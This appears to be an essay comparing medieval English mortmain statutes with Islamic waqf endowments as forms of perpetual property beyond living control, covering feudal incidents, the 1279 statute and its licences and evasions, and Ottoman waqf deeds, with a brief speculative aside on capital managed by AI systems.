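# Mortmain statutes and waqf endowments: perpetual property beyond living control, and the comparison with AI-held capital

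## Property with no owner who can die

Mortmain, from the Old French for "dead hand", is the holding of land by a body, usually a church corporation, that never dies and so never passes the land on. A waqf is an Islamic endowment whose founder makes a property inalienable forever and devotes its income to purposes the founder chooses. English kings legislated against mortmain, most famously in 1279, whereas Islamic law supported the waqf. From about the eighth century to the nineteenth, waqfs supplied much of what modern cities fund with taxes. Kuran's *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001) gives examples ranging from soup kitchens in Istanbul to a lighthouse on the Romanian coast.

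Land held in mortmain and waqf endowments are both perpetual holdings, meaning property held by an institution or governed by fixed terms, with no end date and no owner who can die. They caused trouble for different reasons, which are easier to follow if we first separate ownership into its parts.

### Four roles in one small estate

Suppose a widow owns a watermill with forty acres of meadow. She holds title, so a court will treat the mill as hers. She manages it by choosing the miller and setting the rent, and she benefits from it because she keeps the rent. She can also change the terms, for example by converting the mill from grinding corn to fulling cloth, promising it to a niece and then choosing a nephew instead, selling it, or letting it fall into ruin. People rarely notice that these are separate roles because one living owner usually fills them all.

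An owner can give up the management, benefit and title of a property separately. A widow who owns a mill can hire a steward to manage it, grant the rent to her sister for life, and convey the title to a few friends on the understanding that they hold the mill for her sister's children. Even then, somebody can still decide that the mill should serve another purpose. While the widow lives, that may be her, if she kept that power. Later it may be the children, once they are grown and all agree, or a court.

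Now suppose she writes a deed instead, requiring that the rent buy bread for travellers at the ford forever. Every steward must follow the deed, and nobody may sell the mill or change the terms. After she dies, the mill is still managed and the bread still eaten, but nobody has inherited the power to change the terms. Fifty years later, a bridge opens upstream and the travellers stop coming. The rent accumulates, but the steward has no authority to put the money or the mill to better use.

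The estate has lost living control, which is the power of people now alive to change what a holding is used for, replace its managers or end it. People unconnected with the estate can have this power, such as a judge who can rewrite the deed or a king who can seize the mill. Living control is therefore a matter of degree, and several living people may be able to change or end a holding that looks permanent on paper.

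### Perpetuity, inalienability and the founder's terms

The widow's deed combines several restrictions that lawyers treat separately. Perpetuity means the arrangement has no end date. Inalienability means nobody may sell the asset or give it away. The founder's stipulations are the terms in the endowment deed that bind managers, beneficiaries and courts.

An arrangement can be perpetual without being inalienable. Several offshore jurisdictions and a growing number of American states have dropped the old limit on how long a private trust may last. Schoenblum (1999), in *The Role of Legal Doctrine in the Decline of the Islamic Waqf*, calls the resemblance between these trusts and the waqf superficial, because the trustees of a perpetual trust can still sell land and buy shares. A waqf must be both perpetual and inalienable. A person who declares a house to be a waqf for the poor for twenty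 years has not created a waqf. Schoenblum also cites an example from Indian textbooks in which a clause ending the waqf if somebody mismanages it makes the whole endowment void, although the same deed would be valid without the clause.

By tradition, the ban on alienation began when Umar, later the second caliph, followed the Prophet's advice and gave land at Khaybar in Arabia to charity, on condition that nobody sell it, give it away or inherit it. Kuran doubts how reliable such traditions are as history, since scholars recorded many of them long after the Prophet's death. The traditions had legal authority whether or not they were accurate.

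"Mortmain" has been defined in two ways. The Catholic Encyclopedia's article *Mortmain* quotes one law lexicon that defines it as any possession that makes land inalienable, and other authorities that define it as possession by a corporation. The Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Mortmain*, in the 1778 edition, uses the corporate sense and traces the name to the religious houses, whose purchases left land "perpetually inherent in one dead hand". An abbey that is free to sell its meadow holds it in mortmain in the corporate sense, but not in the lexicon's sense.

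### Corporation, trust and waqf

Had the widow given her mill outright to an abbey, put it in trust or made it a waqf, the roles would have fallen like this:

| Form | Title | Management | Benefit | Power to change the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living owner | The widow | The widow | The widow | The widow |
| Corporation | The abbey, as a legal person | The abbot and his officers | The community | The abbey's living members, within its charter and church law |
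| Trust | The trustees | The trustees | Whoever the trust's creator named | The creator, trustees, beneficiaries or a court, depending on the terms |
| Waqf | God, in most schools of Islamic law | The mutawalli, or manager | The founder's relatives, the poor or another stated purpose | Nobody, unless the deed grants a power |

The law treats a corporation as a person, able to own, sue and change its own rules. Putney's *Powers Incidental To Corporate Existence* lists the powers that every corporation has as a matter of course. The two that matter most for the mill are perpetual succession and the power to make by-laws. Perpetual succession means that the abbey goes on owning the mill as monks die and novices replace them. Lawyers described such a community as an everlasting body in which, in effect, no one ever dies, although each monk's vows made him dead in the eyes of the civil law. But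 living people run the abbey, and if this year's monks regret what their predecessors did with the mill, they can do something else with it.

The trust achieves a similar permanence by different means. Bogert, in *Law of Trusts*, defines it as a right, enforceable only in equity, to enjoy property whose legal title belongs to someone else. Equity was the law of the Chancellor's court. Maitland (1904), in *Trust and Corporation*, explains why fourteenth-century landowners needed such an arrangement. An Englishman could not leave land by will. When he died, his lord collected a payment from an adult heir. If the heir was a child, the lord might take the profits for perhaps twenty years and sell the heir's marriage, and if there was no heir, he took the land. So a landowner would convey his land during his lifetime to five or ten friends jointly, who let him enjoy it and followed his wishes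 after his death. When one friend died, the survivors owned the whole, so nobody inherited anything and the lord could claim nothing. The survivors added new men when few were left.

Maitland calls this arrangement a "wall of trustees." Each trustee was mortal, but with occasional replacements the group could hold property indefinitely, so perpetual ownership does not require a corporation.

The Chancellor's court later gave the trust a second useful feature by treating the fund as separate from the assets it held. In Maitland's phrase, the fund "can change its dress, but maintain its identity". It may be land today, gold coins next year, then railway shares, then Peruvian bonds. Trusts became flexible enough to do much of what a corporation does. The essay *The Common Law Corporation* argues that they offered limited liability and tradable shares to unincorporated businesses, so the two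 forms differ less than their names suggest.

A waqf has a founder, a manager and beneficiaries, as a trust does, but the manager's legal position is different. A trustee holds legal title and can deal with the property as an owner does unless the terms forbid it, while the manager of a waqf, the mutawalli, has no title. In most schools of Islamic law the property belongs to God. The Maliki school, dominant in much of Africa, leaves title with the founder, but that title carries no right to economic use. Schoenblum accordingly describes the mutawalli as a mere superintendent. The traditional waqf was also not a legal person, so the mutawalli appeared in court in his or her own name.

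Kuran describes the relationship in economic terms. The founder is the principal, and the mutawalli is an agent hired to carry out the founder's directives, whose own preferences are irrelevant. The supervising judge is also the founder's agent. Once the waqf existed, even the founder ordinarily could not change its purpose. Kuran uses the term "static perpetuity" for the rule that purpose and management stay as the founder fixed them, which fits one literal meaning of *waqf*, "to stop".

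Miriam Hoexter does not accept that waqf law was frozen. She agrees that it looks inflexible on its face and that endowments in other civilisations were more flexible about both perpetuity and inalienability, but she thinks it wrong to conclude that the jurists were rigid or blind to practical problems. Kuran also reports a good deal of evasion and creative interpretation, but he claims that where the deed was silent, the mutawalli had to start by presuming that the founder would have refused permission.

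### Two different dangers

English kings and barons objected to landowners that could not die. A lord expected his tenant to fight for him. He also expected the feudal incidents, which were the payments and rights he gained when a tenant died, left a child as heir, left no heir or committed a felony. Norman lawyers wanted land held by a man who would die and could forfeit it. An abbey does not die, cannot be hanged for a felony and never leaves an orphaned heir whose marriage the lord can sell.

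The eighteenth-century writer Barrington, quoted in the Catholic Encyclopedia, observed that kings and barons before Henry VIII had no notion that stagnant property might harm the public. They objected to abbeys holding land because they had lost their usual profits from it. On this reading, an abbey that bought, sold and drained its fields as actively as any baron would have been just as objectionable as one that did little with them.

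The objection to the waqf is that its instructions cannot be changed. The mill at the deserted ford would be just as useless if its title passed from one mortal steward to the next, because the problem lies in the terms of the deed. Undying owners and unchangeable instructions therefore require different remedies. A ruler who fears an undying owner can forbid gifts to it or charge for permission to make them. Neither measure helps with the mill, where a living person must have authority to spend the money on something else.

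The contrast is one of emphasis, since each side had some experience of the other's problem. Kuran finds that Muslim rulers were alarmed by the spread of family waqfs, those mainly for the founder's relatives and descendants, because they reduced the tax base, a complaint close to that of English kings. Europe also had founders who left unchangeable instructions, but it began to limit them earlier. English judges were discouraging waqf-like perpetuities as early as the fourteenth century, and a French law of 1560 stopped founders of comparable family settlements from binding more than two generations.

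### Dedieu's wider definition

In *Waqf, Foundations, and Similar Institutions around the World (Eleventh–Twentieth Century)*, the historian Jean-Pierre Dedieu regards the waqf as the Muslim version of something much more common. Concluding a research programme that ran from 2012 to 2016, he finds religious mortmain in Christian Europe, China and Japan on at least as large a scale as in the Islamic world. He provisionally suspects that it may exist wherever individuals own resources.

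Dedieu identifies this kind of property by four features. The assets are exempt from the ordinary rules of sale, mortgage and inheritance, and only the founder's will governs them. A god or other transcendent being is supposed to own them, which helps disappointed relatives accept their losses. Since such an owner cannot collect rent, the foundation needs a complex organisation of administrators, tenants and shopkeepers, who keep a huge share of the gross income. Finally, private and religious interests mix, so a founder's descendants may keep some control, most of the income, or at least the prestige.

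His definition of "mortmain" is wider than the English lawyers' because it includes the founder's unchanging will. It fits a waqf better than a meadow that an abbey owned outright. Its great merit is that it accounts for the many living people who make their living from the place and have views about how to run it, even though the founder is dead and the owner is divine.

Those people also keep it going. Dedieu argues that the original assets decay or become obsolete, and that a foundation with rigid rules survives only if somebody keeps adding resources. It also needs judges inclined to read the law in its favour, who matter more to him than favourable statutes. Some of these judges drew benefits from foundations of their own and would not act against the institution even when the law required it. His firmest evidence is his own study of a single Spanish *mayorazgo*, an entailed family estate,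 across three centuries. He classifies it as a civil holding, not a religious one, although he finds that families used both kinds in much the same way. He leaves the question of how much fresh investment a typical foundation needed to later research. Still, if he is even roughly right, property beyond living control has usually depended on living people who saw a benefit in maintaining it.

Writers on AI now ask about capital with no living owner because software could take over managing it. Abbots, trustees and mutawallis were mortal. They could steal, but they could also use their judgement when the founder's terms had stopped making sense. An AI system might go on following its instructions long after the person who gave them had died, reinvesting the returns and paying for its own upkeep. The law would not have to recognise the system as an owner, since a company or a trust could hold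 title while the system made the decisions. If no living person could claim the assets or change the instructions, the result would be ownerless AI-held capital. The same holding could then have a legal owner that cannot die and instructions that cannot be changed.

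## The English statutes against gifts of land to the Church

English kings restricted gifts of land to the Church because lords profited when a tenant died, and the Church could not die. Most land in medieval England was held by a tenant from a lord, who in turn held it from a greater lord or directly from the king. Each holder owed the lord above him regular service, such as fighting or rent. Lords were also entitled to the feudal incidents, which fell due at irregular intervals and nearly all depended on events in a human life.

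### What a lord gained from a tenant's death

Relief was the sum an adult heir paid to take up an inheritance. In the late eleventh century, William Rufus charged some heirs so much that they were in effect buying back their fathers' land. By the late twelfth century the usual rate was £5 for a knight's fee, the amount of land that owed the service of one knight, but barons had no fixed rate until Magna Carta set one in 1215. The heirs of men who held directly from the king also had to wait. A royal officer called the escheator seized the land, held an inquest to identify the heir, and released the land only after the heir had done homage and paid the relief or given security for it.

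Wardship was worth far more. If a tenant by knight service left a son under twenty-one as heir, the lord took the land and kept its rents and profits until the boy came of age. The lord had to maintain the child and pay the dead man's debts, and he could lose the wardship if he ran the estate down. The king gained the most, because a man who held even one estate directly from the crown by knight service brought all his lands into royal wardship, including those he held from other lords. Land held for rent, in the tenure called socage, was normally exempt. A relative who could not inherit it, often the child's mother, looked after it instead, so a lord lost much less when an abbey acquired land of that kind.

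A lord who had wardship of a child also controlled the child's marriage, and could sell that right so long as the match was not beneath the child's rank. Under the 1217 reissue of Magna Carta, translated in *Magna Carta Libertatum*, a widow could stay single if she wished, but she had to give security that she would not marry without her lord's consent. Lords bought and sold wardships and marriages, and left them in their wills.

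Escheat returned the land itself to the lord when a tenant died without an heir or was convicted of felony. A childless tenant could avoid escheat by leaving the land by will, but only in certain towns. After a felony conviction, the king had the right to strip the land for a year and a day before the lord recovered it. Forfeiture for treason gave all the traitor's lands to the king, whoever the immediate lord was.

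An abbey never triggered any of these incidents, because it had no heirs and a monk who committed murder had no land of his own to lose. It might still owe rent or knight service for a particular property.

To illustrate the amounts, suppose an estate of five knight's fees yields £100 a year. Over a century, four adult heirs succeed and pay relief, and another heir is a child whose wardship lasts ten years.

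| Source of the lord's income | Calculation | From lay tenants | From an abbey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | 4 successions × 5 fees × £5 | £100 | £0 |
| Wardship | 10 years × £100 | £1,000 | £0 |
| Total for the century | | £1,100 | £0 |

The average is £11 a year before the cost of keeping the child, excluding the sale of the marriage and the small chance of recovering the whole estate by escheat. Ten-elevenths of the money comes from one tenant dying before his heir came of age. A lord whose tenants all lived to see their sons grow up would collect only £100 in the century, so most of what he lost to an abbey was income that depended on such a death.

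The king had a partial substitute where he was an abbey's patron, because he could take its revenues while the abbot's post was vacant. Rufus kept abbeys vacant to collect this income. Jones (1975), in *The Crown, Three Benedictine Houses, and the Statute of Mortmain, 1279–1348*, counts vacancy charges among the heaviest burdens on Ramsey Abbey in the early fourteenth century. Lords without such patronage rights had no comparable substitute.

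### From Magna Carta to the statute of 1279

Laymen were complaining about gifts to the Church by the end of the twelfth century. Sandra Raban (1982), in *The Statute of 1279 and Its Antecedents*, connects the complaints with changing ideas about ownership. Tenants had begun to dispose of their holdings as if they were full owners, and lords found it harder to insist that tenants ask them first. Some lords wrote restrictions into their grants.

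Townspeople also objected to gifts of land to the Church, because the tenants of church estates inside a borough usually claimed exemption from its taxes, leaving everyone else with more to pay. Gross (1907), in *Mortmain in Medieval Boroughs*, collected the protests. Royal inquiries in 1275 named fifty-three religious houses with rents or buildings in Lincoln and its suburbs. The next year an Oxford jury reported that the abbot of Osney had acquired property there worth about £300 a year, which no longer paid local tax. Many town charters let burgesses sell or give their land to anyone except monks, and the earliest that Gross lists, for Okehampton in Devon, dates from before 1162. He suggests that complaints like those from Lincoln and Oxford may have influenced the men who drafted the statute of 1279.

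The first national restriction, in the 1217 reissue of Magna Carta, targeted a fraud involving religious orders, such as the Knights Templar, whose royal charters freed their lands from feudal burdens. A man could give his land to such an order, take it back as the order's tenant and claim the exemption for himself. Magna Carta banned this practice and awarded the land to his lord. Honest gifts remained lawful, and the legal treatise *Bracton* reasoned that a lord whose tenant made one had suffered a loss but no legal wrong.

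In 1259, during their conflict with Henry III, the barons secured the Provisions of Westminster, which barred religious houses from acquiring land without the permission of the lord from whom the donor held it. After the king recovered his power, the Statute of Marlborough of 1267 re-enacted most of the Provisions but omitted this restriction.

Edward I's statute of November 1279, *De viris religiosis* ("Concerning men of religion"), went further. According to the preamble, as translated in Fordham's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279*, monks had gone on acquiring land without the lords' permission, services meant for the defence of the realm were disappearing, and lords were losing their escheats. The ban applies to any person, "religious or other", and covers purchases, gifts, leases and any trick by which land might come into mortmain. The text contains no exception for transfers made with the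 lord's consent.

The penalty was forfeiture, and the statute relied on lords to enforce it in their own interest. The immediate lord had a year from the transfer to enter the land and keep it. If he did nothing, the lord above him had another six months, and so on up the chain. If every lord who was of full age, in the country and out of prison failed to act, the king took the land and granted it to a new tenant in return for service towards the kingdom's defence. The other lords kept their wardships and escheats.

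A lord who approved of a gift could therefore do nothing and hope it stood. But if he did not act, the opportunity to seize the land passed to the next lord and eventually to the king, so the king's permission became the one a monastery most needed. Raban stresses that the crown, magnates and lesser landlords had different problems and joined the agitation for different reasons, so the statute probably had no single purpose.

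### Lawsuits, resales and uses

Donors could evade the ban on gifts by deliberately losing a lawsuit. A monastery would claim that it already owned the land, and the donor would fail to appear or offer a weak defence. The court then awarded the land to the monastery, which could say it had received the land by judgment, not as a gift. In 1285 a chapter of the Second Statute of Westminster sent such cases to a jury, which had to decide whether the monastery had a genuine right to the land. If it had none, the lords could claim the land as they could under the statute of 1279.

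*Quia Emptores*, in 1290, addressed a wider problem. Until then, a tenant could dispose of land by making the buyer his own tenant, which added a layer of tenancy. Suppose Alan grants land to Brian for knight service, and Brian grants it to Clare for a pound of pepper a year. If Brian dies leaving a young son, Alan has the wardship but receives only the pepper, because Clare has the land. The statute, printed in the Ames Foundation's *Statutes De Donis and Quia Emptores*, allowed free men to sell their land as they pleased but required the buyer to replace the seller as the lord's tenant. Clare would then hold directly from Alan and owe him the knight service.

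The preamble to *Quia Emptores* lists lost escheats, marriages and wardships as grievances. Sales that involved no abbey could cause these losses, which is good evidence that lords objected to losing the incidents whoever the new holder was. Another clause barred anyone from using the new freedom to sell to move land into mortmain.

By the fourteenth century the common way around the law was the use, in which friends held title to land on the landowner's behalf. To get around the ban, they held it for a monastery instead, and the monks took the profits. DeVine's *The Ecclesiastical Contributions to the Development and Enforcement of the English Feoffment* traces the use to landholders' wish to escape feudal burdens, including the mortmain ban.

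An act of 1391 brought land held to the use of religious houses within the statute of 1279. People who already held land in this way had until the following Michaelmas to obtain a licence or sell. The act also covered land that churchmen had turned into churchyards, and it extended the ban to guilds, fraternities and towns. Townspeople, who had complained for two centuries about landlords that never died, now needed the king's permission to acquire land as a body. Guilds and boroughs outlived their members, so their land, like an abbey's, produced no wardships.

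### How a house obtained a licence

Read literally, the statute of 1279 would have stopped the Church from acquiring any more land. But the king could permit a gift of land to the Church despite the statute by granting a licence to alienate. Raban's *Introduction* (1982) dates the first licence to 1280. Such licences soon became routine.

An applicant first had to pass an inquiry called an inquisition *ad quod damnum* ("to what damage"). According to the National Archives' *Chancery*, a catalogue description of the surviving records, the crown ordered a sheriff, escheator or other local official to find out whether the grant would harm the king or anyone else. The official had to report how the donor held the land, what service it owed, what it was worth each year, what other land the donor would have left and how the gift would affect the donor's standing. If the answers were satisfactory,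 the crown could issue the licence as letters patent. The crown used the same kind of inquiry for a new market, a fair or a road.

Neighbours could therefore object, and some did. Gross describes a Norwich jury of 1331 that considered a proposal to give three houses to the convent of the Holy Trinity. The jurors answered that the gift would harm both king and citizens. They said that religious houses already held a great part of the inhabited city, and that the people living on that land paid no share of the taxes and could not serve on juries.

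The licence might also cost money. Clerks recorded the payment in the chancery's accounts as a "fine", although it was not a punishment. Nichols (2009), in *The Augustinian Canons in the Diocese of Worcester*, examined the licences granted to a group of monasteries in the west of England and found no consistent scale of fines. St Augustine's Abbey in Bristol paid 40 shillings, or £2, to acquire 200 acres valued at only 2 shillings a year. Lanthony Priory, outside Gloucester, paid £20 for a manor worth £12 a year. The rolls record no fine for many other grants. Under Richard II, Lanthony received a licence to take over the revenues of three parishes as thanks for lending the crown 100 marks, about £67.

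By the sixteenth century the usual fine was about three years' income from the land, or £300 on the illustrative estate. Land commonly sold for twenty times its annual yield, so the right to an average of £11 a year in incidents would have been worth roughly £220. On those assumptions the fine more than covered the loss, but it went to the king. If the donor held the estate from a baron, the baron lost the wardships and received nothing unless he charged for his own consent.

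A religious house that expected to keep acquiring land could ask for a general licence, which allowed it to add land up to a stated annual value. It still needed approval for each acquisition, and officials often deducted more from the allowance than the land's stated value. Kenilworth Priory, for example, used up 30 shillings of its allowance on a grant valued at 20. Jones thinks the crown may have been correcting for low valuations. Houses could take decades to use up an allowance. Crowland Abbey in Lincolnshire received permission in 1327 to acquire land worth £20 a year and finished using it in 1398.

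### Acquiring land without one

One way monasteries tried to avoid the price of a licence and the trouble of an inquiry was to take land on a long lease. An abbey in Jones's study leased land for thirty years, paying a flat 40 marks for the first ten years and 40 shillings a year after that. The statute mentioned leases, but a lease with an end date looked less like a permanent transfer than a sale did.

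Another method was to acquire the land through somebody else. In 1456, when the act of 1391 had been in force for sixty-five years, John Joce granted property in Gloucestershire to five men and their heirs. The first of the five was Thomas Heyward, and the prior of Lanthony had a brother of that name. Another entry in the prior's register records that the five were to secure the title for the priory. In return the canons would say a daily mass for the Joce family, make a yearly payment to the poor and keep any remaining income. One witness to the grant had recently served as the county's escheator, the officer responsible for detecting such arrangements. Lanthony had paid £20 for a general licence three years earlier, but Nichols found no sign that the priory counted this land against its allowance.

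Cirencester Abbey seems to have made little effort to hide its unlicensed acquisitions of land. In 1313 a royal record listed fifty-eight people from whom the abbey had acquired land without permission, and Edward II fined it £200. Altogether the abbey paid £234 for more than 130 unlicensed acquisitions, less than £2 each, and Nichols found no case in which it forfeited the land. By 1428, however, the king had seized a manor that Kenilworth had bought without a licence and was collecting £12 a year from it. The king also summoned an escheator, Simon Basset, to answer for taking no action after he discovered illegal purchases by several abbots of Cirencester.

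The 1279 statute set forfeiture as its only penalty, but the crown seldom insisted on it in the cases Nichols examined. From 1312 the crown also let religious houses count illegal acquisitions against their general licences. For a rich monastery, the ban had become more like an uncertain tax, payable in advance or on discovery.

### Was the Church gaining too much land?

Raban questions whether the Church was acquiring land on a threatening scale by the later thirteenth century. Large gifts had already become uncommon. The main period of founding monasteries was over, and by one count fewer than ten new houses of monks appeared in England between 1216 and 1350. Monasteries bought most of the land they added just before the statute, and Raban judges that they were not buying more than their fair share. A run of large purchases in the 1270s may have made the monasteries look more dangerous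 than they were.

Raban's argument concerns how fast the Church was gaining land, not how much it already held. Some estimates put its share at a third of the land in parts of England, so a landlord could reasonably worry about further losses even if the pace had slowed. Raban reads the statute more as an expression of widespread anxiety than as a serious attempt to end all acquisitions.

Raban also rejects the idea that the crown devised licences to make money. The legal historian T. F. T. Plucknett had supposed that property went on flowing to the Church much as before, while the king took what money he could from every gift. Raban points out that licences were scarce in the first twenty years, which is odd if Edward I wanted to sell them. General licences also seem a poor way to raise revenue, since only 33 of the 781 granted between 1309 and 1377 carried a fine. She accepts that later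 governments saw that licences could raise money. The Worcester evidence broadly fits this sequence. Nichols found no recorded fine there before 1300, and Cirencester's heavy penalties began under Edward II. However, early clerks may have left out some payments, since several of Cirencester's licences from 1302 to 1304 mention a fine without giving the amount.

It is harder to tell how fully the licences record what the Church acquired. Raban warns in *The Impact of Mortmain Legislation on the Church* (1982) that they support only the most basic statistics. Historians have to decide whether to count royal gifts, exchanges, cash grants and confirmations, so no two are likely to reach the same total, though she expects them to agree on the broad trend. She also thinks that small illegal purchases on a monastery's own manors were too few to distort the overall picture.

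Jones disagreed after comparing the crown's records with the monks' own registers. He studied three Benedictine houses in the fens of eastern England, Crowland, Thorney and Spalding, between 1279 and 1348. Thorney Abbey's evasions ran "into scores" and accounted for a sizeable part, though less than half, of the land it acquired in the period. Many took place under Abbot William II (1305–1322), who made noticeably few legal acquisitions. Someone relying on the licences alone would conclude that Thorney had nearly stopped buying land under William, when he was one of its busiest abbots.

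Thorney may have been unusual, but it also had an exceptionally careful clerk, whom Jones calls a craftsman. A house with a less careful clerk could have broken the law as often and left no trace. The study therefore weakens the case for treating licences as a measure of the Church's gains after 1279. It weakens Raban's other conclusions much less, because a monastery's evasion of the statute in 1310 is little evidence of how much land the Church was buying in 1270 or why Edward I's government began to issue licences.

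Whether the law slowed the Church's acquisition of land is also uncertain. Raban takes the shortage of licences before 1300 as a sign that it did at first, but Thorney's record shows that such a shortage can easily mislead. Ramsey Abbey invested less in land after 1285 than in the thirty years before, but it was also paying more in tax, vacancy charges and the upkeep of pensioners. Nichols concludes that the statute did not significantly hinder the monasteries he studied. The two smallest, Dodford and Horsley, recorded no acquisitions after 1279, but they had little money and few patrons.

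### The land already in mortmain

The statute of 1279 applied only to transfers made from then on. It did not require an abbey to sell land it already held, or to compensate lords for the feudal incidents they had lost on it. Living people had a say when land was about to pass to the Church, through the lords' right of entry, the local inquiry and the king's licence, but the law gave them no further say once the Church held the land.

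An owner that never died seldom had to sell, so its holdings could build up even if they grew slowly. Nichols found few cases of monasteries giving land up. In one, from 1358, St Augustine's in Bristol gave four house plots to the city's Carmelite friars, another perpetual holder. The great monastic estates lasted until Henry VIII seized them in the Dissolution of the 1530s.

Mortmain law outlasted both the monasteries and feudal incidents such as wardship, which Parliament abolished in 1660. Parliament passed a new act in 1736 because it was concerned that heirs were losing their inheritances. The act stopped people from leaving land to charity by will. A donor had to make the gift by deed at least a year before death and register it in Chancery, which prevented deathbed gifts. Judges had meanwhile developed the rule against perpetuities, which separately limited how long private wealth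 could stay tied up.

The Mortmain and Charitable Uses Act of 1888 consolidated the law and repealed sixteen earlier enactments, including the statute of 1279. It kept the central requirement that a corporation needed a licence from the crown, or the authority of a statute, to hold land in mortmain. The Charities Act repealed this requirement with effect from 29 July 1960.

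## How a waqf deed bound later managers

An English donor needed the king's licence to give land to an abbey, but the monks could then use the land much as they liked. Islamic law let a landowner found a waqf at will but restricted the choices of its later managers. In 1570 a commoner in Istanbul named İskender registered a house in an orchard as a waqf. He would live there and take the orchard's income until he died, followed by his wife, then his children and their descendants. When the family died out, the imam of the neighbourhood mosque would get the use of the property in return for reciting a section of the Qur'an every day in front of the neighbours, wherever he could most easily reach them.

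*Keeping while Giving* (Adıgüzel and Kuran, 2024) takes İskender's case from the city's records. Its sample from those records covers 2,394 deeds made between 1453 and 1923. İskender's deed is short but contains most of what the law required.

### Making a waqf

Founders had to be sane adults who owned the property, and they normally acted alone. Only 36 of the Istanbul deeds have more than one founder, and married couples made half of those. Non-Muslims generally needed special permission, for which the Ottomans charged a heavy fee. A dying founder could give away no more than a third of the estate unless the heirs agreed, according to *Waqf*, which compares the rules of the four Sunni schools of law and the Imami school of Twelver Shi'ism.

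The property had to be usable without being used up, so a field qualified but a sack of flour did not. Jurists of the Hanafi school, which Ottoman courts followed, originally required land or buildings. Abu Yusuf, a pupil of the school's founder Abu Hanifa, also allowed the cattle and tools that belonged to a farm. One reason for preferring land, according to *Towards the Revival of Awqaf* (Kahf, 2022), is that it is the only property that lasts forever by its nature. Ottoman judges later also accepted money, in endowments that became known as cash waqfs.

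The founder then declared the property a waqf. A spoken declaration could be enough, but founders usually had a notary write a deed using standard formulas. The schools disagreed about when the founder could no longer back out. For the Shafi'is, the declaration itself was binding. The Imamis held that it became binding once somebody took possession, which for a cemetery meant the first burial. The Malikis required the manager or beneficiaries to hold the property for a full year.

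A founder could endow a waqf for almost any lawful purpose. Kuran lists waqfs for a guild's picnics and for growing rare roses. *Waqf* states that animals cannot be beneficiaries because they cannot own anything, yet Kuran's list also includes endowments for storks and donkeys.

The founder had to set all the conditions when creating the waqf, because a condition added later had no effect on property that had already left the founder's control. Hanafi and Maliki jurists let founders reserve a right to add or remove beneficiaries, and the Hanafis also let them keep an option to revoke the waqf within a stated period, but only if the original deed provided for these powers. Jurists compared the founder's lawful conditions to the words of the Lawgiver. They followed the founder's intended meaning if they knew it. Otherwise they looked to common usage and then to the literal meaning, as they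 did with the Qur'an.

A waqf needed a mutawalli, or manager. The founder named the first one and usually set out how to choose successors. Many founders appointed themselves. Malik, after whom the Maliki school is named, distrusted self-appointment because people might forget over time that the property was a waqf, or the founder's heirs might keep it. The mutawalli of a family waqf normally took 10% to 15% of the income, hired the staff and paid the beneficiaries.

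A local judge settled disputes and could replace a mutawalli who neglected or abused the job. Hanafi jurists treated any clause that took away this power as void, although at least one Imami jurist allowed a founder to keep the judge out of the waqf's affairs altogether. Judges mostly reserved close supervision for charitable waqfs, so a family like İskender's might have little contact with the judge unless the relatives quarreled.

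### Who owned the property afterwards

Jurists disagreed about who owned the property once the waqf was binding. *Waqf* gives these positions:

| School | Owner | Waqf for a fixed term | Who benefits if the named beneficiaries die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | Nobody | Void | The poor |
| Maliki | The founder, without the right to use it | Valid | The founder's nearest poor relatives |
| Shafi'i | Nobody, in the preferred view | Void | The founder's nearest relatives, in one of two views |
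| Hanbali | The beneficiaries | Void | The founder's nearest relatives |
| Imami | No longer the founder, in the main view; some jurists say the beneficiaries own a private waqf and nobody owns a public one | Void | The founder's heirs |

Khashan (2022) explains in *Ijtihad-based Developments of the Waqf System in Islam* that property belonging to nobody is, in strict theological terms, God's. If nobody on earth owns a house, nobody can sell it or take it back after ten years. The Malikis, however, held that the founder remained the owner, so a ten-year waqf suspended his use of the house and then returned it to him. They also honoured a clause that let the founder or the beneficiaries sell. Under the Hanbali view, the property had passed to the beneficiaries, so it did not go back to the founder, although his relatives might receive its income if the beneficiaries died out.

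Modern accounts group the schools differently. *The Waqf (Ḥubus)* (Trifiletti, 2026) says that the Hanbalis agreed with the Hanafis that the property passes to God, and that the Shafi'is agreed with the Malikis that the founder keeps bare title. Opinion also varied within schools. Abu Hanifa thought that the founder remained the owner unless a ruler or administrator approved the waqf or the founder had made it take effect at death. Islamonweb's *The Concept of Waqf in Islam* reports that Abu Yusuf disagreed with him. *The Classical Muslim Law of Waqf* (Wagay and Nabi) finds that Hanafi jurists never settled on one answer.

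Trifiletti thinks the doctrine of ownership affected what founders did. Trifiletti argues that God's ownership gave Ottoman families more protection from the state, while family waqfs were less common in Maliki North Africa. But Adıgüzel and Kuran cite research showing that the Maliki rules did not stop people from sheltering wealth in Tangier or Tunisia. The Malikis also barred founders from benefiting from their own waqfs, but founders routinely got round this by naming a young child as beneficiary and managing the property for the child. Most founders probably cared less about the theory of ownership than about whether the property would be safe.

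### Eighth-century origins

Jurists built this body of law on very little scripture. The Qur'an never mentions the waqf. Khashan counts nine verses that interpreters later connected with it, compared with 70 on zakat, or obligatory almsgiving. In seven major collections of hadith (reports of what the Prophet said and did), he counts 60 reports on the waqf and 845 on zakat.

The fullest of these hadiths is the story of Umar's land at Khaybar. Umar directed its yield to the poor, his kin, travellers and guests, and to freeing slaves. Whoever managed the land could eat from it within reason. The story gave later jurists a precedent for including both family and charitable causes as beneficiaries, and for paying the manager. In another hadith, a person's good deeds end at death except for ongoing charity, useful knowledge and a child who prays for the parent. Jurists came to read "ongoing charity"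 as referring to the waqf.

Khashan regards the earliest waqfs as individual acts of charity rather than part of a system. State supervision began in Egypt in the 730s, under the judge Tawba ibn Namir. He had seen people misuse endowed property, and he feared that managers would deny it was a waqf and leave it to their own children. Kuran dates the waqf's legal form to about 755.

Kuran attributes the timing to a change in what rich Muslims owned. In seventh-century Arabia they had mostly held herds and merchandise, which they could move. Under the later dynasties that ruled from Syria and Iraq, wealth was mainly farmland and city buildings, which owners could not hide from tax collectors. Rulers also paid high officials largely in land grants, and an official who fell from favour could lose everything. Roman law already protected temple property as sacred. Muslim jurists extended a similar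 protection to property endowed for any lawful purpose, which in some schools included the founder's own upkeep.

### Why people founded waqfs

A waqf could earn its founder merit with God long after death. In 1672 Dilgüşa Hatun, a woman of rank, endowed 400 kuruş (silver coins) to be lent at interest. The interest would support her during her life and then pay for prayers for her soul and her relatives' souls. Yaqeen Institute's *Financing Kindness as a Society* traces the waqf to the central place of charity in Muslim life and to the need to prepare for death and inheritance. Kuran accepts that piety mattered but doubts that it was the most important factor.

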